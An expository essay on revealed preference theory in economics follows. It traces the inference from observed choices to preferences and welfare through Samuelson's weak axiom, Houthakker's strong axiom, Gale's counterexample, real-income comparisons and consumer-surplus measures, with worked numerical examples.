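# Revealed preference theory and inferring welfare from observed choice

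## The inference from what people choose to what is good for them

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics concerned with what an observer can learn about a person's preferences from her choices. If a shopper picks a salad over a sandwich that costs the same, an observer can safely report that she took the salad, but economists usually also want to conclude that she prefers it and is better off with it. The economist Douglas Bernheim uses a similar case to show why this inference is attractive. Suppose a policy will lead a woman named Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Whether this makes her better off seems to be a matter of opinion, but whether she would choose the salad is a matter of fact. If answering the factual question also tells economists whether she is better off, they can evaluate the policy from evidence.

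The welfare step is the inference from "she chose A over B" to "A is better for her than B". It has been central to economists' judgments about policy for more than half a century, and designers of AI systems now face it too, because they infer from people's behaviour what a system should do for those people. An observer has to infer from a person's visible movement which option she understood herself to be choosing, from that choice what she prefers, and from that preference what is better for her. Any one of these three inferences can fail while the others hold.

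### What the chooser took the option to be

People choose based on what they believe their options are. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma can take one of two closed boxes. There are apples in the red box and pears in the yellow one. She looked into both some time ago, but she now misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. She likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box. An observer who knows what the boxes contain, and assumes Norma does too, will wrongly conclude that she prefers pears to apples.

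Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, which concern outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which concern the means to those outcomes. In his example, Norma's ranking of fruits is direct and sound, while her ranking of the boxes that contain them is indirect. Most of the choices an observer can see are indirect. If a shopper chooses a salad because she wants to feel well for the rest of the afternoon, she may be wrong about whether it will have that effect. Bernheim does not draw a sceptical conclusion from this. Someone who has eaten plenty of apples and pears knows what eating them is like, and he holds that the evidence of faulty judgment from behavioural economics (the branch that draws on psychology) concerns limited domains. This is more reassuring about a familiar choice such as lunch than about a pension plan, which the shopper will choose only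 once.

Even when the chooser makes no mistake, an observer can also misinterpret the choice by describing the options in too little detail. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, points out that hardly anyone has a standing preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer". People prefer coffee with their cereal at seven in the morning and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. A description of an option has to include everything about it that matters to the chooser, some of which the observer won't be able to see.

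### From a choice to a preference

A menu is the set of options from which a person chooses. The shopper's menu has two options. In the theory of consumer demand, the options are bundles, meaning lists of quantities of goods, and the menu is the budget set, which contains every bundle the consumer can afford at current prices. If she has $12, and salads cost $6 and sandwiches $4, her budget set contains seven bundles in whole units, ranging from nothing to two salads or three sandwiches. If the price of a sandwich rises to $7, only four bundles remain: nothing, one sandwich, one salad, or two salads. She may then buy something different because her menu has changed, but her ranking of the bundles need not have changed.

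A preference relation is one person's ranking of options. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce the idea through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the person must say that she prefers x, that she prefers y, or that she regards them as equally desirable. Her answers form a preference relation if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires an answer for every pair, so "I can't compare them" is not allowed. Transitivity requires that if she finds x at least as desirable as y, and y at least as desirable as z, then she finds x at least as desirable as z. Osborne and Rubinstein take the ranking to describe a mental attitude, which a person can have towards the weather or towards works of art she will never see. Other economists treat it as only a summary of how she chooses.

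Osborne and Rubinstein tested transitivity with an online questionnaire of 36 questions comparing nine holiday packages two at a time. Of about 1,300 responses, 85% violated transitivity at least once. The median participant gave inconsistent answers on six of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter of participants were inconsistent about one set in which two of the three packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the hotel, food and price listed in a different order. The questionnaire is long and tiring, and six sets out of 84 is a small share. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a consistent ranking lies behind whatever people choose.

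Even if the shopper has a ranking, her choice establishes less about it than it seems to. She may have taken the salad because she prefers it, or because she was indifferent and had to take something. If soup had also been on the menu and she had still chosen the salad, the observer would not know how she ranks soup against sandwiches.

The more serious failure occurs when no single ranking of the options, as the observer describes them, fits the person's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest. When the fruit basket holds one last apple, she politely takes nothing. When it holds an apple and an orange, she takes the apple. An observer would infer from the first choice that she prefers nothing to an apple, and from the second that she prefers an apple to nothing.

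The natural way to make Erna's choices consistent is to treat taking the last apple and taking one of two fruits as different options, which she ranks differently. This is surely right about Erna, but the same method can remove any inconsistency. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. His inconsistency disappears if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options. The observer therefore needs a rule about which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This seems sensible, but applying it requires a view about what is reasonable to care about, which nobody can derive from a record of choices.

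### From a preference to welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) sorts their theories into three families. According to mental state theories, welfare consists in experiences such as pleasure or happiness. According to objective list theories, it consists in having certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whatever one's attitude to them. According to preference satisfaction theories, people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer.

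If either of the first two families is correct, a preference is at best evidence about welfare. The shopper may be a good judge of what will please her or keep her healthy, but her preferring the salad does not make it good for her. The third family makes what she prefers good for her by definition only if every preference counts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few people defend that view. The more common versions appeal to the preferences a person would have after calm deliberation with full information, which an observer at a lunch counter cannot easily discover.

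A preference can be well informed and carefully considered and still not be about the chooser's own life. Suppose the shopper believes that eating meat is wrong. She would enjoy the sandwich more, and it would do her no harm, but she takes the salad for the sake of the animals. She knows what she is choosing and prefers it all things considered, but it does not follow that the salad is better for her. Acting on her principles may sometimes be part of her own good. But if it always were, no one could give up something of their own for the sake of something else, and people evidently do.

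This case points to a general difficulty with the word "preference". If a person's preferences include her concerns for other people, justice and tradition, they explain her choices rather well but are a poor guide to her welfare. Restricting them to her concern for her own life makes them a better guide to her welfare, but her choices then no longer reveal them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it does not seem possible to tie preference strongly to both choice and welfare. *On Sense and Preference*, by the philosopher James Fanciullo, likewise distinguishes two senses of the word, one closely connected only with choice and the other only with welfare.

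Standard welfare economics infers welfare from choice by adding premises, among them that people seek to benefit themselves when they choose. Bernheim knows that philosophers object to these premises, but he replies on practical grounds that a notion of welfare can fall short of the philosophical ideal and still be worth using if it captures important aspects of well-being. This reply is reasonable for most everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch. It is weakest for choices that people make largely out of duty or loyalty, because the inference then depends mostly on the premise that they are seeking their own benefit.

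### What a utility function records

Economists usually write a preference relation down in numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a higher number means a higher place in the person's ranking. Suppose the shopper ranks the salad above the sandwich and the sandwich above the soup. Here are two utility functions for her:

| Option | First set of numbers | Second set of numbers |
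|---|---|---|
| Salad | 3 | 100 |
| Sandwich | 2 | 2 |
| Soup | 1 | 1 |

Both sets of numbers predict the same choice from every menu that could be made up from these three foods, because both rank the foods in the same order. With all three on offer she takes the salad, and with the salad gone she takes the sandwich. The sets differ in the gaps between the numbers. In the first, the salad is as far above the sandwich as the sandwich is above the soup, while in the second it is 98 times as far. No choice among the foods could show which set was right, because the numbers represent only their order. A function of this kind is called an ordinal utility function. The 100 does not mean that she likes the salad fifty times as much as the sandwich, or that it does her fifty times as much good.

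Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if u is a utility function for a person's ranking and f is any increasing function, meaning that larger inputs always give larger outputs, then f(u) represents the same ranking. This is because f(u(x)) is at least as great as f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) is at least as great as u(y), which is exactly when the person finds x at least as desirable as y. They also show how to construct a utility function for any finite set of options. Whatever the person ranks lowest gets the number 1, whatever is lowest among the rest gets 2, and so on until no options remain. This method requires the ranking to be transitive. If someone preferred salad to sandwich, sandwich to soup and soup to salad, the salad's number would have to be larger than itself.

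Choices between gambles can narrow down the numbers. Suppose the shopper is indifferent between a sandwich for certain and a coin toss between the salad and the soup. If she ranks gambles by their average utility, the first set of numbers fits, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. The second set does not, since the average of 100 and 1 is 50.5. Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that it does not follow that the numbers now measure how much good each lunch does her. That conclusion assumes that risk to a person's good is neither good nor bad for her, so that one unit of benefit for certain is worth exactly as much as an even chance of two units or none. The shopper may be indifferent because the sandwich is halfway between the other two in how much good it does her, or because it is less than halfway and she dislikes taking risks with her lunch. Broome allows that there is a theoretical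 defence of the assumption, but the definition of utility does not supply it.

Saying that someone "maximises utility" therefore means only that she ranks no available option above the one she takes. This is as true of a glutton as of a woman who gives her lunch away because she would rather a hungry stranger had it. The phrase also implies nothing about pleasure. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma says at a party that she would be happier drinking wine than soda, but she drinks soda because she has to drive home. A utility function that represents her choice assigns the higher number to the soda.

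Much of the confusion comes from the word "utility". Broome (1991), in *Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who used it to mean the tendency of an object to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". Modern economists define utility as the value of a function that represents preferences, but they also use the word to mean a person's good when they add up a policy's effects on different people. Mixing the two meanings makes it easy to argue that people maximise their utility, that utility is their good, and hence that people choose what is best for them. The first premise is true by definition in the modern sense, at least for someone who has a consistent ranking and acts on it. The second is true in the older sense. Neither sense makes both premises true by definition, so the conclusion needs some other support. Broome thinks the ambiguity has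 encouraged economists to accept the conclusion anyway.

Before 1938 economists had come to distrust utility because nobody could measure it. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, credited Vilfredo Pareto with showing that observed conduct reveals how a person ranks options but doesn't determine a particular utility function, so the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 represent that ranking as well as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Paul Samuelson complained in 1938 that utility, once discredited as a psychological concept, could explain behaviour only circularly. For example, a shopper is said to take a salad because it has more utility for her, and the evidence that it has more utility is that she took it.

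## Samuelson's attempt to do without utility, 1938 to 1950

In response to the complaint that nobody could measure utility, Hicks and Allen had kept only the consumer's ranking of bundles of goods. Samuelson, then a graduate student at Harvard, thought even this assumed too much. His 1938 paper opens by describing the history of demand theory as the steady removal of assumptions. Economists had dropped the assumption that the utility of one good is independent of how much a person has of the others, and then the assumption that utility is measurable. They still relied on indifference curves, each of which joins all the bundles that a consumer ranks equally. If a shopper would as soon have two apples and five pears as three apples and three pears, both bundles lie on one curve, and the curve's slope between them shows that she would give up two pears for one more apple.

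Samuelson objected that economists can learn no more about these slopes from introspection than they can about utility. They assumed, for example, that the more apples a shopper already has, the fewer pears she will give up for another apple. He asked why anyone should believe this, except that it leads to demand that looks plausible in the market. But economists can't explain demand with an assumption they accept only because it fits demand. In his view, a good deal of the latest work on demand still showed "vestigial traces" of utility.

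Lionel Robbins, another leading economist of the period, used similar words to express nearly the opposite judgment. As Hands (2007) recounts in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, Robbins thought the ordinal view had already removed the last vestiges of hedonism, the doctrine that people act for the sake of pleasure. Robbins was looking for traces of pleasure, whereas Samuelson was looking for anything an observer could not see, including a ranking in the shopper's head.

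An observer can see prices, quantities and spending, so Samuelson proposed to start from those. He also wanted a theory that evidence could contradict. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) said that the old circular explanation, without utility, reduces to "people do what they do". A postulate about purchases improves on this only if some purchases would contradict it.

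### The weak axiom

Economists now call Samuelson's central postulate the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, then A is directly revealed preferred to B. Under the weak axiom, B is then never directly revealed preferred to A, so if she buys B on another day, A must be beyond her budget that day.

In symbols, let p·x stand for the cost of bundle x at prices p, that is, each price times the quantity of that good, added up. The shopper buys x at prices p and a different bundle y at prices q. The weak axiom then requires:

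if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y.

This shopper violates the weak axiom. On Monday apples cost $1 each and pears $2, and she buys two apples and four pears. On Friday apples cost $2 each and pears $1, and she buys four apples and two pears.

| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $10 | $8 | 2 apples and 4 pears |
| Friday | $8 | $10 | 4 apples and 2 pears |

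On each of the two days she spends $10 on one bundle when she could have bought the other day's bundle for $8. No utility function can make each purchase the single best bundle in her budget, because it would have to assign each bundle a higher number than the other.

The axiom implies two conditions that Samuelson had at first listed as separate postulates. If a consumer faces the same prices with the same income twice, she must buy the same bundle both times, since otherwise each bundle would have been affordable when she bought the other. And if all prices and her income double, her budget set is unchanged, so her purchase must be too.

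Two conflicting purchases are evidence that a shopper is inconsistent only if her tastes stayed the same between them. The shopper may have had excellent reasons for both if, for example, a friend who loves apples was coming to stay on Friday. We can't tell from her receipts, which record only prices and quantities. The example of Erna and the last apple raised the same difficulty earlier.

### The law of compensated demand

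The best-known claim about demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, has exceptions. In the standard one, which Samuelson mentions in his lecture, Irish peasants depend so heavily on potatoes that a higher potato price impoverishes them, and they buy more potatoes because they can no longer afford anything better. A price rise makes a good more expensive relative to other goods, and it also makes the buyer poorer. The weak axiom leads to a definite prediction once the second effect is removed.

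To remove it, we adjust the shopper's income after the price change so that she can just afford her old bundle. Let p and x be the old prices and bundle, and q and y the new ones. We assume that she spends all her income and that y differs from x.

1. At the new prices both bundles cost exactly her adjusted income, so q·y = q·x. Writing y − x for the list of changes in quantity, this means q·(y − x) = 0.
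2. She bought y when x was affordable, so y is directly revealed preferred to x. By the weak axiom, y must have been too expensive when she bought x. Hence p·y > p·x, or p·(y − x) > 0.
3. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives (q − p)·(y − x) < 0.

In words, if each good's change in price is multiplied by its change in quantity, the sum of the results is negative. When only one price changes, all the other terms are zero, so she must buy less of that good if its price rises.

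To illustrate the general case, suppose the fruit shopper has $8 on Friday, just enough to buy her Monday bundle of two apples and four pears at Friday's prices. She buys one apple and six pears instead. That bundle would have cost $13 on Monday, when she had $10, so her choices are consistent with the weak axiom. The price of apples rose by $1 and she bought one fewer, so the product of the two changes is −1. The price of pears fell by $1 and she bought two more, so the product is −2, and the sum is −3. If she had spent the $8 on three apples and two pears, the sum would have been +3. That purchase would have broken the weak axiom, because the bundle would have cost only $7 on Monday.

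Samuelson derived the law from one condition on pairs of purchases, without referring to utility, indifference or anything else about the shopper's mind. An observer with the right pair of receipts could refute that condition. Economists already had the law from utility theory, but there it depended on assumptions about the shopper's unobservable ranking. Samuelson's derivation is the strongest evidence that his 1938 project could work.

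### Drawing an indifference curve from purchases

In 1948 Samuelson returned to the indifference curve and looked for a way to derive it from data. Ian Little, an Oxford economist, had shown that with two goods and enough well-chosen observations of prices and quantities, an observer can trace a line equivalent to an indifference curve. Samuelson offered another proof.

Such a construction starts with a bundle A that the shopper buys at some prices. Her budget line contains all the bundles that cost exactly what she spent. The observer moves a short way along it to a bundle B, which ranks below A because she could have had B and took A. The observer then finds the prices at which she would buy B, moves a short way along the new budget line to C, and carries on. The result is a broken line of bundles that all rank below A. The observer can build a similar line of bundles that rank above A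 by finding a bundle she buys when A is affordable, then one she buys when that bundle is affordable, and so on. If her purchases change smoothly with prices, the two lines close in on a single curve as the steps get shorter. That curve serves as the indifference curve through A, although the observer never asked the shopper whether she was indifferent between any bundles.

Samuelson now described the theory differently, writing that the individual "reveals his preference pattern" by his market behaviour, provided that a consistent pattern exists. He also claimed that the whole theory of consumer behaviour could rest on "operationally meaningful foundations in terms of revealed preference".

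The construction depends on chains of comparisons, but the weak axiom concerns only pairs. In a chain, the observer never sees the shopper choose A over C, and infers that C ranks lower because the shopper chose A over B and B over C.

### A cycle that no pair of purchases reveals

With three goods the gap between pairs and chains becomes serious. Suppose the shopper has $10 a day and buys one kilogram of a single fruit each day, at these prices per kilogram:

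| | Apples | Pears | Plums | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $10 | $9 | $20 | Apples |
| Tuesday | $20 | $10 | $9 | Pears |
| Wednesday | $9 | $20 | $10 | Plums |

On Monday she bought apples when she could have bought pears, so apples are directly revealed preferred to pears. She could not afford plums, which cost $20. On Tuesday pears are directly revealed preferred to plums, and she could not afford apples. On Wednesday plums are directly revealed preferred to apples, and she could not afford pears. Any two of these days satisfy the weak axiom, because no two fruits are each revealed preferred to the other. But over all three days her choices rank apples above pears, pears above plums and plums above apples, so no utility function can make each purchase the one best bundle she could afford.

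Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that this cannot happen with only two goods, because any cycle must then contain a pair of purchases that violates the weak axiom. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, work out exactly which prices allow a hidden cycle when there are more goods. They first divide each day's prices by that day's spending, so that every budget equals 1. A hidden cycle is impossible if, in every set of three days, one day's prices are all at least as high as, or all no higher than, some weighted average of the other two days' prices. If even one set of three days fails this condition, some set of purchases at those prices will pass the weak axiom and still form a cycle.

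To see why the condition works, suppose Monday's prices are no higher than some average of Tuesday's and Wednesday's, and that the purchases form a cycle in which Monday's bundle is directly revealed preferred to Tuesday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's, and Wednesday's to Monday's. The second link means that Wednesday's bundle was affordable on Tuesday. It was also affordable on Wednesday, so it is affordable at any average of those two days' prices, and therefore on Monday. Monday's bundle is then directly revealed preferred to Wednesday's, but the last link has the reverse, so the cycle contains a conflicting pair.

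The prices of two goods always meet the condition. One of the three days has the middle apple price, and some average of the other two days' prices matches it. The pear price in that average must be either no lower or no higher than the pear price on the middle day. The prices of the three fruits in the table fail the condition. On Monday plums cost more than on either other day and pears cost less, so Monday's prices are neither all above nor all below any average of the other two days' prices. The same is true of Tuesday and Wednesday, with different fruits.

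The example of three days of shopping leaves a gap, because Samuelson's theory was about demand functions, which give a purchase for every possible combination of prices and income. A complete demand function that satisfied the weak axiom everywhere might never contain a cycle, and in the 1950s several economists argued that the weak axiom was sufficient. In 1960 the mathematician David Gale gave a counterexample, a demand function for three goods. Hosoya (2022), in *On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out the chain of purchases. With 9 to spend at prices (9, 16, 12), Gale's consumer buys one unit of good 1, although 0.6 units of good 1 with 0.3 units of good 3 would also have cost 9. Eight more steps of the same kind lead to a unit of good 3, then to a unit of good 2, and finally back to the unit of good 1, yet no two purchases violate the weak axiom.

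Gale's explanation of why no ranking could produce this demand function had a gap. His test excludes only smooth utility functions, so it did not rule out a ranking that no smooth utility function represents. Hosoya shows that the chain alone rules out every complete and transitive ranking, because any such ranking behind the purchases would have to place one unit of good 1 above itself.

### Houthakker's strong axiom

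The Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker had already proposed the remedy in 1950. His strong axiom extends the ban from pairs of bundles to chains of any length. If each bundle in a chain of distinct bundles from A to Z is directly revealed preferred to the next, then Z is never directly revealed preferred to A. The fruit shopper violates this axiom on Wednesday. A later version, the generalized axiom, allows for indifference and suits finite sets of purchases.

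Houthakker argued that, under some technical conditions, demand satisfies the strong axiom exactly when it comes from maximising a utility function. Peters and Wakker (1996) credit the same result to the French mathematician Jean Ville, who published in 1946. It is easy to show that utility maximisation implies the strong axiom. If the shopper always buys the bundle with the highest utility in her budget set, utility falls with every link of a chain, so the chain can never return to where it began.

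The other half starts from purchases alone and has to produce a ranking, but chains of purchases leave many pairs of bundles unconnected. Hirofumi Uzawa's 1959 version fills these gaps by counting x as at least as good as y whenever no chain of purchases runs from y down to x. Hosoya gives the conditions under which this definition works. Besides satisfying the strong axiom, the consumer must spend all her income, and every nonempty bundle must be one she would buy at some prices and income. At prices near any given level, a small change in income must also never alter her bundle by more than a fixed multiple of that change. Uzawa's definition then yields a complete, transitive and continuous ranking that a utility function can represent, and she always buys the highest-ranked bundle she can afford.

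Hosoya points out that Houthakker's argument assumed a differentiable utility function. In 1966, Marcel Richter proved, without any smoothness assumption, that a demand function comes from maximising some complete and transitive ranking if and only if it satisfies the strong axiom. Richter's theorem guarantees only a ranking, and some rankings are too irregular for any utility function to represent, so Uzawa's conditions still matter to anyone who needs a utility function.

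Some economists tried to keep the weak axiom and add a condition milder than a ban on all cycles. Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, proves that the weak axiom plus a "regularity condition" is equivalent to the strong axiom. Sakai compares a reference bundle with what the consumer would buy at fixed prices as her income rises. The condition rules out any interval of incomes over which chains of purchases rank what she buys both above and below the reference bundle. A bundle ranked both above and below another is already part of a cycle, so the condition assumes much of the strong axiom. Cherchye and colleagues report a similar finding about a regularity condition of Uzawa's. Walter Bossert showed in 1993 that, for continuous demand, Uzawa's condition implies the strong axiom by itself, without the weak axiom.

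The strong axiom also implies a property called symmetry, which an observer can look for in demand data. Suppose the price of tea rises slightly, and the shopper gets just enough extra income to afford her old bundle. Her coffee purchases change by some amount for each cent of the price rise. If the price of coffee had risen instead, with the same kind of compensation, her tea purchases would have changed by the same amount for each cent. Cherchye and colleagues explain that symmetry holds automatically when there are only two goods, but is an additional prediction of utility maximisation when there are three or more. The weak axiom is enough for the law of compensated demand, but symmetry requires the strong axiom.

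### From eliminating preference to revealing it

Samuelson accepted Houthakker's result. Although he had wanted to get rid of utility in 1938, he wrote in 1950 that he had soon seen that the weak axiom could take economists "almost all the way" to new foundations for utility theory.

The economist Stanley Wong made this change the centre of a book-length attack, *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (1978). He argues that Samuelson's papers on the subject are inconsistent with one another and that Samuelson did not complete the programme. In Wong's reading, the 1938 paper offers a replacement for utility theory that refers to nothing unobservable. The 1948 paper offers a way of constructing indifference curves from market data, which is of no use to an economist who has rejected those curves as illegitimate. In the 1950 paper, Samuelson then accepts that revealed preference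 theory and ordinal utility theory are logically equivalent. According to *Samuelson's Revealed Preference* (Vienneau 2009), a short summary that sides with Wong, Wong counts this equivalence as a defeat for the 1938 programme, while Samuelson presented it as the programme's successful completion.

If Samuelson's theory and utility theory are equivalent, his attempt to do without utility can be called a defeat. Any purchase that counts against one theory also counts against the other, so he could not call utility theory empty without saying the same of his own.

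The reply is that before Houthakker nobody knew exactly what utility theory implied about purchases. The strong axiom answers Samuelson's original complaint because it identifies behaviour that utility theory excludes, such as fruit purchases over three days that reveal a cycle of preferences. On this view, the equivalence made utility theory testable rather than circular, and economists could keep using utility functions as a convenient shorthand.

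Samuelson's Nobel lecture shows why the shorthand is useful. For a firm that buys 99 inputs, a cautious empiricist could record 99 separate demand functions, each depending on 99 prices, but if the firm maximises profit, all of them follow from a single revenue function. Physicists similarly use one rule, that light takes the path requiring the least time, to describe both reflection in a mirror and the bent appearance of a leg in the bath. The rule doesn't imply that light has a purpose, and a utility function recovered from purchases can likewise summarise them without implying that the buyer is trying to maximise utility.

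Historians disagree about whether Samuelson really changed his mind. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, calls this "Das Paul Samuelson Problem" and treats revealed preference as a family of theories with different purposes. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that it is misleading to picture the young Samuelson as bent on freeing economics from utility. According to Moscati, he tried out conflicting approaches in 1936 and 1937 and advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. Samuelson gives this some support in a paper from later that year, which Wong himself quotes, where he says that his new theory "included all the elements of the previous analysis". Samuelson also recalled in 1970 that the idea came to him in a classroom argument about the shape of indifference curves, and that from the beginning he had wanted to know what maximising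 ordinal utility implied for observable purchases. That recollection, after three decades of success, is weaker evidence than what he published at the time, and the opening of the original 1938 paper does read like an attack on the whole apparatus of utility theory.

Moscati's dates make it hard to accuse Samuelson of a reversal in 1948, but they are a weaker answer to Wong's logical point. Readers who took the 1938 paper literally and hoped for an account of demand without preference did not get one. Houthakker's theorem shows which purchases are consistent with a ranking, but not whether the shopper has such a ranking in mind or merely buys as if she did. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands quotes a standard graduate textbook that presents the two approaches side by side, one starting from preferences and the other from choices.

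The change of vocabulary still mattered for welfare. Saying that a shopper satisfies the strong axiom describes her purchases, whereas saying that she has revealed her preferences suggests that the purchases have uncovered something about her. This makes the step from choice to welfare look smaller than it is, though none of the theorems supports that step.

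## How choice became a measure of welfare, 1940s to 1970s

Economists had practical reasons to infer welfare from choice, even though no theorem supported the inference. Governments wanted to know whether their people were richer than before, how much a new road was worth to the drivers who would use it, and how much harm a tax did. Records of prices and purchases were plentiful, and revealed preference theory offered a way to get answers from them.

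### Comparing real incomes

Real income means income adjusted for changes in prices. Suppose a shopper spends her whole weekly income on bread and milk, and an economist has her receipts from two different years:

| | Price of a loaf | Price of a pint | She buys | Cost of the first basket | Cost of the later basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $2 | $1 | 10 loaves and 10 pints | $30 | $32 |
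| Later year | $3 | $2 | 12 loaves and 8 pints | $50 | $52 |

A consumer's income rose from $30 to $52, but prices rose too. In the later year she could have bought her old basket with $2 to spare, but she bought a different one, so the later basket is directly revealed preferred to the first. She could not have afforded the later basket in the first year, so her choices satisfy the weak axiom. An economist would conclude that her real income has risen.

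It is harder to say by how much, because the price of the first basket rose by 67% and that of the later one by 62.5%. *Gottfried Haberler's Contributions to the Theory of Index Numbers* credits Haberler, who taught Samuelson, with the first argument that two such figures are upper and lower bounds on the true rise in the price level. Haberler published the argument in 1927. It requires the shopper's preferences to stay the same throughout.

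*Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (Pigou 1951) explains why a lot depends on that requirement. Pigou, whose earlier book *The Economics of Welfare* had largely founded the subject, imagined two students of identical temperament who make the same tour of Europe, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels, as each is used to doing. He saw no reason to suppose that the rich student has a better time, though he allowed that at any given moment a person prefers having more to having less. He concluded that once incomes pass a moderate level, further increases may add little to welfare in the long run. If he was right, the shopper's real income, as measured from her receipts, could rise for decades without making her any happier.

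Comparing whole nations is harder still. If the figures in the table were national totals, some people could still have had less bread and less milk in the later year. Economists hoped to avoid this problem by considering how a country could have shared out its output, regardless of how it actually did. Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, showed that a higher index of national income does not establish that, for every way of sharing out the first year's output, the later year's output could have been shared out to make everyone better off.

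### What a price cut is worth

To evaluate a road or a tax, economists need to know how much people gain or lose in money, not just how they rank the options. *The New Science of Pleasure* (McFadden 2013) traces the usual method to Jules Dupuit, who in 1844 used a person's demand curve to measure what she gains from a purchase. Alfred Marshall later called this gain consumer's surplus.

Suppose the price of coffee falls from $4 to $2 a bag, and a shopper with $100 to spend buys 14 bags instead of 10.

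| | Coffee | Spent on coffee | Left for other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 bags at $4 | $40 | $60 |
| After | 14 bags at $2 | $28 | $72 |

As the price falls, each one-cent drop saves her a cent on every bag she buys at that price. If her purchases rise steadily from 10 bags to 14, they average 12, so she saves $24 over the whole $2 fall. This is the increase in her consumer's surplus, and on a graph it is the area to the left of her demand curve between the two prices.

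Dupuit's measure is exact only if an extra dollar is worth the same to her throughout. A price cut makes her slightly richer, which may change what a dollar is worth to her, so John Hicks replaced the single measure with two. The compensating variation is the most that someone could take from her after the price cut while leaving her as well off as she was before it. The equivalent variation is the least that someone would have to give her at the old price to make her as well off as the cut would. In symbols, let V(p, y) be the highest utility she can reach when coffee costs p and her income is y. Then:

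V(2, 100 − compensating variation) = V(4, 100)

V(4, 100 + equivalent variation) = V(2, 100)

An observer who knows only the two purchases can't solve these equations but can put limits on the answers. Suppose someone takes $20 from the buyer after the price cut. With the remaining $80 she can still buy her old 10 bags for $20 and have $60 left for other things. She is therefore at least as well off as before the cut, so the compensating variation is at least $20. Now suppose the price stays at $4 and someone gives her $28. With $128 she can buy 14 bags for $56 and have $72 left, which is what she would have had after the cut. The $28 therefore makes her at least as well off as the cut would have, so the equivalent variation is at most $28.

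If she would buy more coffee whenever she had more income, the compensating variation is the smaller of the two, so both lie between $20 and $28. If income didn't affect how much coffee she bought and her demand were a straight line, both would equal the $24 of consumer's surplus.

The same numbers give the cost of a tax. Suppose coffee costs $2 a bag to supply, however much people buy, and a $2 tax raises the price to $4. If the shopper's income doesn't affect how much coffee she buys, she loses $24. The government collects $2 on each of the 10 bags she still buys, or $20, and nobody receives the other $4. Economists call this $4 loss a Harberger triangle, after Arnold Harberger, who used such triangles in the 1960s to estimate the losses from American taxes.

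In 1971 Harberger published what he called an open letter. He asked economists to accept three postulates as the conventional framework for cost-benefit analysis, the practice of approving a project if its total benefits exceed its total costs. The first is that the price a buyer will pay for a unit in a competitive market measures its value to her. The second is that the price at which a seller will supply a unit measures its value to him. The third is that analysts should normally add up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Under the third postulate, a project that gives $30 to a rich family and costs a poor one $20 has a net benefit of $10.

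Harberger urged economists to adopt these postulates as a convention and did not claim to have proved them. The convention has been very successful. Atkinson observed in *Economics as a Moral Science* (2008) that economists often make judgments about welfare but now seldom discuss the foundations of those judgments.

### Where "could afford" becomes "is better off"

The calculation for the price cut moved from purchases to welfare by inferring that the shopper would be at least as well off with $80 because she could still buy everything she had bought before. Arithmetic shows that she could afford those purchases. The conclusion about welfare follows if "well off" means only her place in the ranking that explains her purchases, since a larger choice cannot force her down her own ranking. If it means how well her life is going, the conclusion needs support beyond the record of what she bought.

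Economists still reason this way. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed price preference*, describe a consumer who buys three units of fresh produce and one pizza when each costs $1. When produce goes up to $2, she buys one unit of produce and four pizzas. Neither basket is revealed preferred to the other, because each time the other basket cost more than she spent. But she paid $6 for the second basket and could have bought it for $5 at the earlier prices, so she must prefer those prices. In general, they write, a price change that lowers the cost of the same bundle "must make the consumer better off".

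Deb and colleagues applied the idea to household spending surveys from Canada and the United Kingdom, and estimated what share of households various price changes had helped or harmed. The upper and lower limits on these shares were almost always less than ten percentage points apart, which is impressive for such limited data and would be useful to a finance ministry. However, the estimates measure only which prices households would prefer, assuming nothing else important to them has changed. A larger survey would not settle whether their lives went better.

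### Three premises that the axioms do not contain

Bernheim, writing in 2016, set out what standard welfare economics has to assume in order to get from choice to welfare:

1. Each person is the best judge of her own well-being.
2. Coherent and stable preferences govern her judgments.
3. Those preferences guide her choices, and in choosing she seeks to benefit herself.

He later revised these premises, but they describe the traditional practice well. None of them follows from the axioms of revealed preference, because a person can satisfy the axioms while any one of the premises is false.

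A man who believes that a useless tonic protects his heart may buy it every week, buy less when its price rises, and fully satisfy the strong axiom. His purchases would be the same if the tonic worked. The first premise fails because he is a poor judge of what the tonic does for him.

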